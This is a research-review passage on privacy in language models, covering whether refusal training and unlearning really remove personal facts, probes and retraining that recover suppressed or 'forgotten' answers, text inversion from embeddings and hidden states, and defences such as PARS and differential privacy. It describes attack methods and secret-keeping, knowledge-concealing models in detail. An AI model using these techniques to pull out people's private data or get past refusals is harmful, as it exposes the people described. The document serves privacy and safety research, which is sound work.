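Experiments with refused answers have a basic difficulty, which is that nobody knows exactly what the model has stored. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided it by giving models secrets of their own choosing. They trained three kinds of model:

- One gave hints about a secret word but never said the word.
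- One followed coded instructions without revealing what they were.
- One answered everyday questions as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as an auditor. It was given a single exchange and the kind of secret to look for, and it tried to guess the secret. In some trials it also received readings from the secret-keeping model's middle layers, either words strongly associated with the hidden state or short descriptions of features in it.

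On everyday questions, the readings made the auditor's guesses considerably more accurate in most cases. The same kinds of readings from the original model, before it had learned the secret, helped slightly with the coded instructions, which that model could already partly decode. In the other cases, they didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor. This comparison shows that the useful information came from what the model had learned, not from clues in the question.

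Internal readings worked less well when the question asked for the secret directly. They still helped with the coded instructions and the user's gender, but methods that used only the model's text succeeded more than 90% of the time on both. Almost nothing worked well for the secret word. Someone who has downloaded a model may therefore have easier ways past a refusal than reading its hidden states.

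Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker readings by noting that a model can decline a direct question without using the secret, in which case the hidden states may not contain it. This is an obstacle to reading Oskarby's religion, because the chat model may refuse a question about a named person's religion without ever retrieving "Quaker". That would protect her only if the model retrieves her religion in response to a question about it. On the geometric account from Ravfogel and colleagues, however, the fact is already in the hidden state at her surname, whatever the user asks.

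Secret-keeping models are probably easier to read than ordinary ones. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the secret word and the user's gender consisted of a few hundred examples, nearly all related to the secret. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general and made internal readings of the secret word unrealistically effective. The researchers then added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, which reduced the problem. The secret is also relevant to almost everything these models do, whereas Oskarby's religion is one of a vast number of facts that a large model may have learned, and is relevant to very few conversations.

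Models' outputs show signs of the same problem. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) built detectors to identify from a model's short stories whether it is concealing knowledge of an unrelated topic. The detectors almost always caught models that had learned to conceal through extra training, and these models' writing was less fluent and more repetitive. When the instruction to conceal came from a prompt instead, the detectors were much less reliable, and for models with 70 billion parameters or more they did no better than chance.

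### Suppression in widely used models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural example in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on such topics. The researchers selected 100 that one of the censored models often got wrong and kept 90 for the test. They also compiled more than 1,500 facts that a truthful model might mention.

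Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced 26% of the facts in ten attempts at each question, and 73% after further training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects. The new training data did not contain the facts, so the model must have contained them already. This is good evidence that developers can suppress information in a model's output without removing it from the model, at least for well-documented public events.

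Reading the hidden states added less. The researchers trained probes on answers about unrelated subjects, placing each answer once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The probes then detected fairly well whether a censored answer was false. But asking the model to judge its own answer worked about as well in the smaller of the two Qwen3 models and better in the larger. Such a probe is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know the truth, because it doesn't supply the right answer when it rejects a false one. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features that people can label, but found little about the suppressed facts beyond what the words in the text already revealed.

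Altering a model's hidden states, rather than only reading them, can also draw out personal information that the model has memorised or refuses to give. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) report this result.

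### The missing test

Nobody seems to have repeated the refused-answer experiment on a much larger model, or on checkable facts about ordinary people. In October 2026, Tsatsos still described Shrivastava and Holtzman's work as the only direct study of whether probes transfer from a base model to its chat version. Liu and colleagues extended their wider experiments to models with 32 billion parameters, but studied only refusals produced by an instruction. Casademunt and colleagues tested censored models with up to roughly 400 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-397B), but examined only the text the models produced.

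The premise could be more or less likely to hold in larger models. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes worked best on their largest model, and larger models need fewer mentions to learn a fact, so their hidden states may contain more facts that they refuse to state. But developers may give large models more extensive post-training than these small models received, which could change the hidden states more.

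A direct test could combine existing methods. Researchers could plant biographies of invented people in a model's training data, as *Hubble* did, but include each person's religion and give some people a religion that their names do not suggest, for example by making someone with a typically Danish name a Quaker. They could then train the model to refuse questions about religion and probe it before and after. If the probe still identified the religions that the names do not suggest, the refusal training would have left those stored facts in place.

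## Hidden, erased or never learned: what defences change

Suppose Hanne Oskarby asks a developer to stop its model from revealing that she is a Quaker. The developer could hide the fact, erase it from the model, or keep it out of the next model's training data. Chat users might see the same reply in all three cases, but someone reading the model's hidden states could get very different results.

Hiding a fact changes what the model outputs. Refusal training does this by adjusting the weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and filter the replies, add an instruction to the prompt, or edit the activations. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for removing memorised information, warns that methods that don't change the weights may leave the underlying representation intact. Someone who downloads the weights can skip these steps and get the original hidden states.

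Erasing a fact, or unlearning, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The material to remove is the forget set, and examples of what the model should keep form the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition. Imagine that the newsletter had called Oskarby a Catholic instead. If unlearning truly removes her religion, it should produce the same weights in both cases, apart from random variation in training. With θ for the trained weights, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the true answer, this means

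*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess. After perfect erasure, a probe would still return a group guess for Oskarby, probably "Lutheran", so a good test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the newsletter.

The developer can instead prevent the model from learning her religion, either by leaving the newsletter out of the training data or by limiting how much any one passage can change the weights. If that works and no other page mentions her religion, the hidden states can again contain only a guess.

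### Early tests of deletion

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) deleted single facts from GPT-J and tried to recover them. They deleted the facts by model editing, which changes selected weights so that a particular question no longer produces a particular answer. They then applied the model's final step to hidden states from its middle layers, as Geva and colleagues had done, and collected 20 candidate answers. The deleted answer was among them 38% of the time. Rewording the question and sampling the model's replies, without looking inside it, succeeded 29% of the time.

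They allowed 20 candidates because an attacker might try several passwords, or harass someone at several possible email addresses. Religion has so few likely answers that 20 candidates would be far too many.

Patil and colleagues tried removing the answer from both the middle layers and the output. This cut the success rate of the attack on hidden states from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge. The defence worked less well against attacks it was not designed for.

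Deeb and Roger let the attacker retrain the model. They divided the unlearned facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. They retrained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If it answered correctly, the information must still have been in its weights.

Three unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3 8B. One raised the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, one disrupted the hidden states for forbidden topics, and one trained the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pre-training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

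The results differed for invented people's birth years, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen these people, and it reached at most 31.2% on four-option multiple-choice questions. For two of the three unlearning methods, accuracy after retraining stayed below 35%, so retraining recovered little or nothing. RMU, the method that disrupts hidden states, still left most of the information recoverable.

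Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pre-training, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests using fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. Many tests with fictional people have this weakness. Oskarby's newsletter, by contrast, would have been part of pre-training.

Deeb and Roger also trained a model to hide some invented people's birth years while still giving other people's, which is closer to what a developer would need for Oskarby. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The researchers had frozen the layers that stored the facts, so they knew the information was still there. Retraining can therefore undo hiding even when only selected people's information is hidden.

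A probe may miss information that a model still holds. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes performed poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, even though other attacks could recover the supposedly removed knowledge.

### How an output can leak nothing

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues proved in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026) that a model's hidden states can retain a fact even when its output reveals nothing about it.

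A hidden state with two numbers is enough to show how. Suppose that unlearning has set the first number to 1 for everyone, but that the second is still 1 for Quakers and −1 for Lutherans. The final step uses only the first number:

score for "Lutheran" = first number

score for "Quaker" = −(first number)

Oskarby's state is (1, 1) and her Lutheran neighbour's is (1, −1). Both get scores of 1 and −1, so the model answers "Lutheran" with a probability of 88% for either. Nobody could distinguish the two by asking the model repeatedly, but a probe that reads the second number in the state would be right every time.

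The theorem extends this to an output that depends very slightly on the second number. Let *v* be a direction in the hidden state, and let ε be the most that a step of length 1 along *v* can change any answer's score, ignoring changes that raise or lower all the scores equally. (Such changes don't affect the probabilities.) Write *S* for the sensitive fact and μ for the average position along *v* of states with a given value of *S*. Then

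information about *S* in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

information about *S* in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the noise along *v*, and the entropy power *N*(μ) measures how spread out μ is. Only the first bound contains ε, so leakage from the output can shrink to zero while the hidden state keeps its information.

In the example, suppose Quakers and Lutherans are equally common and the second number shifts each score by 0.01 in opposite directions. The output then contains at most 0.0001 units of information about a person's religion, compared with 0.69 units if it revealed the religion with certainty.

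The second bound is less useful for an attribute like religion because it assumes that μ varies continuously. If μ has only a few possible values, *N*(μ) and the bound are both zero, even though the hidden state may still contain the information, as it does in the example. The two bounds also aren't fully comparable, because the first holds the prompt fixed and the second does not. The theorem shows only that a model can hide a fact in this way, and experiments are needed to find out whether unlearning methods produce such models.

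### Probing every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this on three standard benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and MUSE includes news articles and questions about them. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and they used its biology questions. They applied several existing unlearning methods to each model, and the models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

For each layer, the researchers trained a probe that turns the layer's hidden states into text. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's own final step and learns to produce the forgotten answers. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%.

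On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods left more information recoverable from the hidden states than from the model's output. On the news articles, the unlearned models seemed to have lost most of the original wording, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it. For questions about the articles, probes in the last few layers outperformed the output. In one example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for an event, while probes a few layers before the end gave the right one.

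On the biology questions, three methods reduced leakage from the output to nearly zero, but the probes still recovered a substantial amount of information. RMU, which had resisted linear probes in an earlier study, leaked information to these text-producing probes.

An outsider might not be able to do the same, because training such a probe requires the answers to other questions in the forget set, which a developer has no reason to publish. The outsider could perhaps guess that certain public figures had asked for deletion and look up the facts. An auditor working with the developer would already have the answers.

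The probe may also have learned some answers from its own training examples. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, about 20 each. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets, but do not report keeping each author's questions in the same set. A probe might train on 16 answers about an author and be tested on the other four, and an author's birthplace can be a good clue to their language. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using unrelated facts. They also checked for it with a model that had never seen the birth years, a control that Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report.

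Their results are therefore good evidence that an unlearned model's hidden states can contain information its output doesn't show, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could read Oskarby's religion from the model after a developer had tried to erase it, especially if the stranger had only her name.

### Training a model against probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). During unlearning, probes at four layers keep learning to extract the forgotten material, and the model's weights change to make them fail. The model minimises

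forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average probe loss

The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the forgotten material, and the retain loss is low when it still produces what it should keep. The last term lowers the total loss when even a well-trained probe makes large errors. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

The table compares PARS's score on each measure with the best score from any other method. All scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better except in the last row. "After retraining" means after the researchers briefly trained the unlearned model on part of the forget set.

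| Measure | Original model | Best other method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors: forgotten answers | 26.7 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| Invented authors: leakage over 64 attempts | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| Invented authors: answers after retraining | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| News: forgotten answers | 63.7 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| News: leakage over 64 attempts | 96.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| News: article wording after retraining | – | 39.5 | 26.8 |
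| News: answers after retraining | – | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| News: answers the model should keep | 55.2 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

PARS clearly helped prevent retraining from restoring the wording of news articles. Its other gains were small, and much leakage remained. Reisizadeh and colleagues call the result for the invented authors perfect forgetting, but their table gives it a score of 13.0. They also report that, after retraining, PARS leaked 61% less article wording and 19% fewer answers than a rival method, SAM, but the reductions calculated from their table are about 35% and 10%.

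Some of the remaining leakage may be luck, since a model that had never read about these authors could also guess some answers correctly in 64 attempts. Measuring how much would require such a model for comparison.

PARS added about two hours to training runs that otherwise took one or two, and needed 15% to 50% more memory. On the news benchmark, the model lost about a quarter of its score on material it was supposed to keep, though other methods caused similar losses. PARS may also protect mainly against the kind of probe it trains with, as the defence from Patil and colleagues did.

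### The least likely answer

An attacker may not need hidden states. In August 2026, Hu, Tian and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten details from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers (*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*).

They invented 400 people by combining 20 first names with 20 surnames, and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on questions about these people until the models had memorised the answers. They then applied five unlearning methods:

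- **Gradient ascent** runs training in reverse, changing the weights to make the correct answer less likely.
- **Gradient difference** does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.
- **Gradient ascent with a KL penalty** instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.
- **Preference optimisation** trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.
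- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** also makes the correct answer less likely, but its effect fades once the probability has fallen well below its original level.

Making an answer extremely unlikely can leave a trace of it. A model that had never seen a person's insurance number would give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. After memorising the number, it gives the right digit a probability close to 100%. Gradient ascent lowers that probability, and nothing in the method stops it at 10%. If the right digit ends up at 0.001%, it is just as easy to identify as before, because it is much less likely than the other nine.

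Hu and colleagues gave the model the question and the beginning of the answer, then at each step chose the least likely character that fitted the format. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, this recovered up to 97% of the characters in the forgotten postcodes in the right position. The forget set for postcodes contained only five people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but random guessing would get only about 7% of the characters right.

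The next table shows the average error for two attributes in one set of runs, where 0 is a perfect answer and 1 is the maximum error. For birth years, an error of 0.05 means the answer was off by one year. The attack chose the least likely characters for the first three methods and the most likely ones for NPO.

| Method | Year of birth, normal reply | Year of birth, attack | Insurance number, normal reply | Insurance number, attack |
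|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The high errors in the normal replies don't mean that the first three methods erased more than NPO. The invented birth years range from 1975 to 2005, and picking one at random would give an average error of about 0.49. NPO's error is therefore close to that expected from a model that never knew the year. The other models often replied with nonsense, such as a string of repeated digits, which counts as a large error even though the real answer can still be recovered.

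Some postcode information remained after NPO. When the researchers collected several of the most likely postcodes from an NPO model, the closest was nearer to the true postcode than the closest of the same number of random postcodes.

Preference optimisation mostly hid the answers, much as refusal training does. When Hu and colleagues stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from replying that it didn't know, its error fell from 0.82 to 0.03 for year of birth and from 0.85 to 0.10 for blood type. It fell less for insurance numbers, from 0.53 to 0.33. In the larger model, the error for blood type remained at 0.40.

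Hu and colleagues included the control that the layer-by-layer probes lacked. They fine-tuned another model on the same data without the forget set, and choosing that model's least likely answers had little effect on its error. This is strong evidence that the attack recovered information about the invented people rather than just guessing well. But the attack used the exact format of each answer, and the researchers chose either the least or the most likely characters depending on the unlearning method. An outsider who didn't know the method would have to try both and might not know which result to believe.

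The same problem could arise for religion. Suppose a developer used gradient ascent to remove the link between Oskarby and Quakers, and the model then assigned "Quaker" a far lower probability for her than for invented people with similar Danish names. That difference could reveal her religion. If the model had learned almost nothing about it from the newsletter, the attempt to delete the link might make her religion easier to find.

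### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid some of these problems by removing personal details from the data before training. Google did this for its first open Gemma models, but *Gemma* (2024) reports that the models still memorised some text that Google's tools classed as potentially personal. For the third generation, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the outputs classed as memorised. Both tests measured only whether the models recited training text, so they don't show whether the models had learned facts about people.

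Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a more transparent attempt in *Apertus*. Apertus is a pair of Swiss open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers also published the code for reconstructing the training data. They filtered the data because anyone with the weights can undo protections added after pre-training.

Their filter for personal information finds email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers by matching patterns of characters, and replaces them with neutral markers. The developers did not use it on mathematics and code, where it made too many mistakes. The filter would leave the newsletter unchanged, because a sentence about a hydrologist at a Quaker meeting has no recognisable format to match.

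Apertus's developers also honoured websites' requests not to be used for AI training, including for pages collected before the request. In January 2025 they checked the settings of up to two million of the largest web domains and removed older text from those that had opted out. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages.

The newsletter could easily stay in the training data. The developers might not have checked a small town's website. They also treated a site's text as usable if its settings were no longer available, so a page that has disappeared from the web could remain in the data.

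Removing duplicate passages wouldn't help Oskarby much either, because the newsletter mentioned her religion only once. For someone with more coverage, removing duplicates may leave reworded reports of the same fact, and the *Hubble* models learned well from reworded reports.

### Making passages harder to recite

Apertus also used a training method called the Goldfish loss. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a passage. The Goldfish loss skips about 2% of them, so the model gets no practice at predicting those tokens. If it later reproduces the passage, it is likely to get at least one of the skipped tokens wrong. Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped in identical copies of a passage.

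To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from old books to the training data between 1 and 128 times. Even after 128 repetitions, the models' continuations were on average about as similar to the original text as they were for passages the researchers had not added. This was true for both models and for prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

The protection failed for some famous texts, including Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Many slightly different copies of these texts exist online, and a difference as small as a line break can change which tokens the model skips, so it may learn a token from one copy that it skips in another. Of 10,672 test passages, the models closely reproduced 22, all from such well-known works.

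This is reassuring about recitation, but the method isn't designed to stop a model from learning facts. The word "Quaker" in the newsletter would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of falling in a gap. If other articles mentioned Oskarby's religion in different words, the gaps would fall elsewhere.

### Limiting what any passage can teach

Differential privacy limits how much a single piece of training data can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular passage. A randomised training procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *A* of possible models,

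P(*M*(*D*) in *A*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *A*) + δ

This ε is unrelated to the one in the theorem about outputs. When ε is small, training with the passage and training without it produce any given model with similar probability, so someone examining the model can learn little about whether the passage was there. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Unlike the other defences described here, this one offers a guarantee covering anything that can be calculated from the weights, including hidden states, probes and relation operators.

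Developers usually do this by limiting each example's influence on the weights, then adding random noise to the combined update from each batch. The model can still learn patterns that appear in many examples, but the noise hides details that appear in only one.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 1 billion parameters that Google pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

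Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the training data included a sequence describing Oskarby as a Quaker. Leaving aside δ, nothing they find in the weights should multiply the odds by more than e², or about 7.4, so their estimate should rise to at most about 7%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the sequence appears more than once. With two copies, the odds could rise by a factor of up to 55, and with seven copies by a factor of more than a million. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, although they used documents from most sources fewer than three times. These factors are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much smaller.

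Sinha and colleagues tested about a million 100-token training passages for discoverable memorisation. They detected none, even when they allowed for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount.

Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

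Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differentially private models often fill gaps in their knowledge with false statements. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, an automatic checker judged 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims to be correct, compared with 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mix of data. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of the articles existed. A privately trained model may therefore give a confident but wrong answer about a person like Oskarby, which could also cause harm.

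Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a model needs to see a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 rounds. Without differential privacy, the pretrained version could learn a fact that appeared once per round. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per round (900 times in total).

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn some facts. VaultGemma, trained with an ε of only 2, can answer some trivia questions. Each training update used about half a million sequences, so a fact that appeared in many of them, as a celebrity's profession might, could probably still stand out from the noise, but the religion of someone mentioned in a single newsletter would not.

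Developers sometimes apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which would not protect Oskarby. Sinha and colleagues warn that this gives a false sense of security, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and the model may already have memorised personal information during pre-training. Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning with differential privacy left a model's earlier knowledge largely intact.

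The developers of VaultGemma and Apertus measured whether their models could reproduce training text. Neither team reports using probes or relation operators to look for facts about people in the hidden states.

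## Attributes of the person who wrote the text

So far, this report has covered risks to people whose names an outsider types into a model. Models also process text that people write themselves, such as emails, search queries and questions to a chatbot, and the resulting vectors can reveal attributes of the writer.

Suppose Anders Velmose, another invented person, sends a chat assistant this message: "Hanne Oskarby wants me to take the minutes on Sunday, but my insulin pump beeps during the silence." The hidden state at the last token may contain information about both people. If the model has learned that Oskarby is a hydrologist, her name can bring this stored attribute into the state. The message also suggests that Velmose has diabetes and attends Quaker meetings. The state can encode these inferred attributes even if the model has never seen any text about him.

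An outsider needs only the model's weights to read Oskarby's attributes, because anyone can type her name. To learn about Velmose's diabetes, an attacker must obtain the vectors that a model computed from his private message. Refusal training and unlearning don't protect him, because the information comes from what he wrote and not from the model's weights.

### How the vectors leave their owner's control

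Many services compute an embedding, a vector that summarises a whole passage, to find passages with similar meanings. Companies keep the embeddings of their documents in vector databases, which chatbots search for material relevant to a user's question. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that an organisation might store only embeddings to hold less personal data, even though someone can still recover text from them.

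*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes devices that run a model's early layers and send the resulting hidden states to a server, which completes the computation. Some retrieval systems save the hidden states of sensitive documents for later use, and people who train a model together exchange numbers computed from their private data. In each case the text stays where it was, but a thief, a server operator or another participant may see the vectors.

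If the model's weights are public, such an attacker can run the model on millions of texts and record the vector for each. This produces the pairs of texts and vectors needed to train a probe or a program that turns vectors back into text. The attacker can also test a guess about the text behind a stolen vector by running the guessed text through the model and comparing the resulting vector with the stolen one.

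Keeping the weights private doesn't always prevent this. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, describe black-box access as seeing only a model's outputs. Some models output embeddings, so anyone who can pay for access can collect pairs of texts and embeddings. Hiding which embedding model a search system uses may not help much either. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified the model from a list of candidates by sending unusual queries and checking which public documents the system returned.

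### Personas in a chatbot's hidden states

Li, Song and Fan (2022) studied this risk in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, before today's assistants existed. They trained a GPT-2 chatbot on a public dataset of conversations whose speakers had short profiles, made up of sentences such as "I am a vegan". About 32,000 of the utterances were each matched to one of 4,332 different profile sentences.

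The attacker in the experiment could send text to the chatbot and see the resulting hidden states, but not the weights. A small neural network predicted one of the 4,332 sentences from the final-layer state at the end of an utterance. It was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always choosing the most common sentence.

As a defence, Li and colleagues trained the chatbot against a simulated attacker, much as the later PARS method does with probes. A new attacker trained on the protected chatbot was right only 0.5% of the time and gave the same answer for 82% of the utterances, usually "My favorite color is blue".

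The protection was weaker when there were fewer possible answers. When the researchers merged the sentences into eight broad topics, such as food, pets and jobs, the defence cut the attacker's accuracy from 72% to 30%, still above the 23% that always choosing the most common topic would have scored. Religion also has few likely values, so the near-perfect result for 4,332 sentences may not apply to it.

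The attack often recovered something the speaker had just said. In one successful example, it matched the utterance "Cool, I am a vegan" to the sentence "I am a vegan". Li and colleagues don't report comparing the attack with a classifier that reads the utterances themselves, so their results show that hidden states leak information to someone who lacks the text, but not that the chatbot inferred anything its users hadn't said.

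### Turning a vector back into text

An attacker can also try to reconstruct the whole message, which is called inversion. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced a widely used method called vec2text. One network makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The program then embeds the guess, and a second network compares the two embeddings and revises the guess. These last two steps repeat until the embeddings nearly match.

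At its best, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a replication, reached 94% in the same setting, but only 4.8% in another where the original had reached 60.9%. Longer texts are harder to recover. The original method scored 96 out of 100 for overlap in short word sequences on questions of about 16 tokens, but 15 on news passages of 128 tokens.

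Elaasar and Lopes tested the method on newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open weights) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
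| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. The health-related texts were user instructions rather than medical records, and their higher scores may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered sensitive details. This can't be inferred from the scores, because a reconstruction could name the right illness but count as a failure for missing a comma, or be mostly right but name the wrong illness.

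Hidden states give an attacker more to work with than an embedding, because there is one for every token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never produce the same hidden state, even at the last token alone. Write *r*(*s*) for the final-layer state at the last token of a text *s*. Under the conditions of the theorem, which they argue modern language models satisfy, the following holds with probability one:

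*s* ≠ *s′* ⟹ *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s′*)

The proof shows that two texts can share a state only if the weights take exceptional values. Random starting weights have zero probability of taking those values, and ordinary training doesn't move the weights onto them.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first token depends only on that token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the model's vocabulary until one produces the observed state. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, this takes at most *T* × *V* attempts, whereas trying every possible text could take *Vᵀ*. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a ten-token text would take at most 1.3 million attempts with SIPIT, compared with up to roughly 10⁵¹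 by trying every text.

The program SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. With a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on average. SIPIT requires the model's weights. Efficiently recovering a text from only its last state is a harder problem, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work.

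Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower search on GPT-2 and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token web passages exactly. Most errors involved common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly. Someone who stole a state for Velmose's message would therefore be more likely to recover "insulin" than "but".

Their attacker can also detect mistakes without seeing the original text, which someone who probes for Oskarby's religion cannot do. If the recovered words are right, running them through the model reproduces the stolen states almost exactly. After a wrong word, the mismatch is vastly larger.

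Service providers can add noise to vectors, but a little noise may not be enough. SIPIT provably still works if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the states of the two most similar candidate tokens. Another proposal is to multiply embeddings by a secret number, but according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), this has no effect in practice because an attacker can rescale every vector to the same length.

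### Activations exchanged during training

Large models need more memory than most computers have, so people sometimes split the layers among several. Each computer runs its layers and passes the hidden states to the next. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, asked what one participant could learn from the hidden states that pass through their computer while someone else fine-tunes a model on private data.

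In the experiment, the attacker controlled the third of six stages. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly, which makes the theft hard to notice, but records the incoming states. To decode them, the attacker downloads the public model from before fine-tuning, runs its early layers on Wikipedia text, and trains a second network to turn the resulting states into text. This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers so little that the public and private models produce almost the same states for the same passage.

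The private data in the main test were randomly generated personal details. Dai and colleagues compared their attack with two ways of prompting the fine-tuned model to output those details. The table shows the share of details recovered exactly by the attack and by the better of the two prompting methods.

| Model | Emails, prompting | Emails, stolen states | Phone numbers, prompting | Phone numbers, stolen states |
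|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 4% | 55% | 0% | 25% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 18% | 62% | 1% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 42% | 0% | 16% |

Prompting draws on what the finished model has memorised, while the stolen hidden states come from the text as the model reads it. Llama 3 often produced a placeholder instead of an email address, which the researchers suggest may come from its earlier safety training. The attacker still read 42% of the addresses from its hidden states.

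Short, familiar details were the easiest to recover. The attack recovered 95% to 100% of birthdays and 89% to 98% of jobs, but at most 22% of Bitcoin addresses, which are long and random. A religion is usually a single common word, so its recovery rate would probably be closer to that of jobs. The attack worked poorly or not at all when the attacker's decoding network had a different design from the model under attack. Attackers can avoid this problem when the model's weights are public, because the design is published with them.

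### Asking a model about the writer

Someone who has the text can simply ask a language model about its writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested this on posts by real Reddit users. The best model's first guess about attributes such as location, income and sex was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and worked 240 times as fast. Neither removing explicit identifying details from the text nor the models' safety training prevented these inferences.

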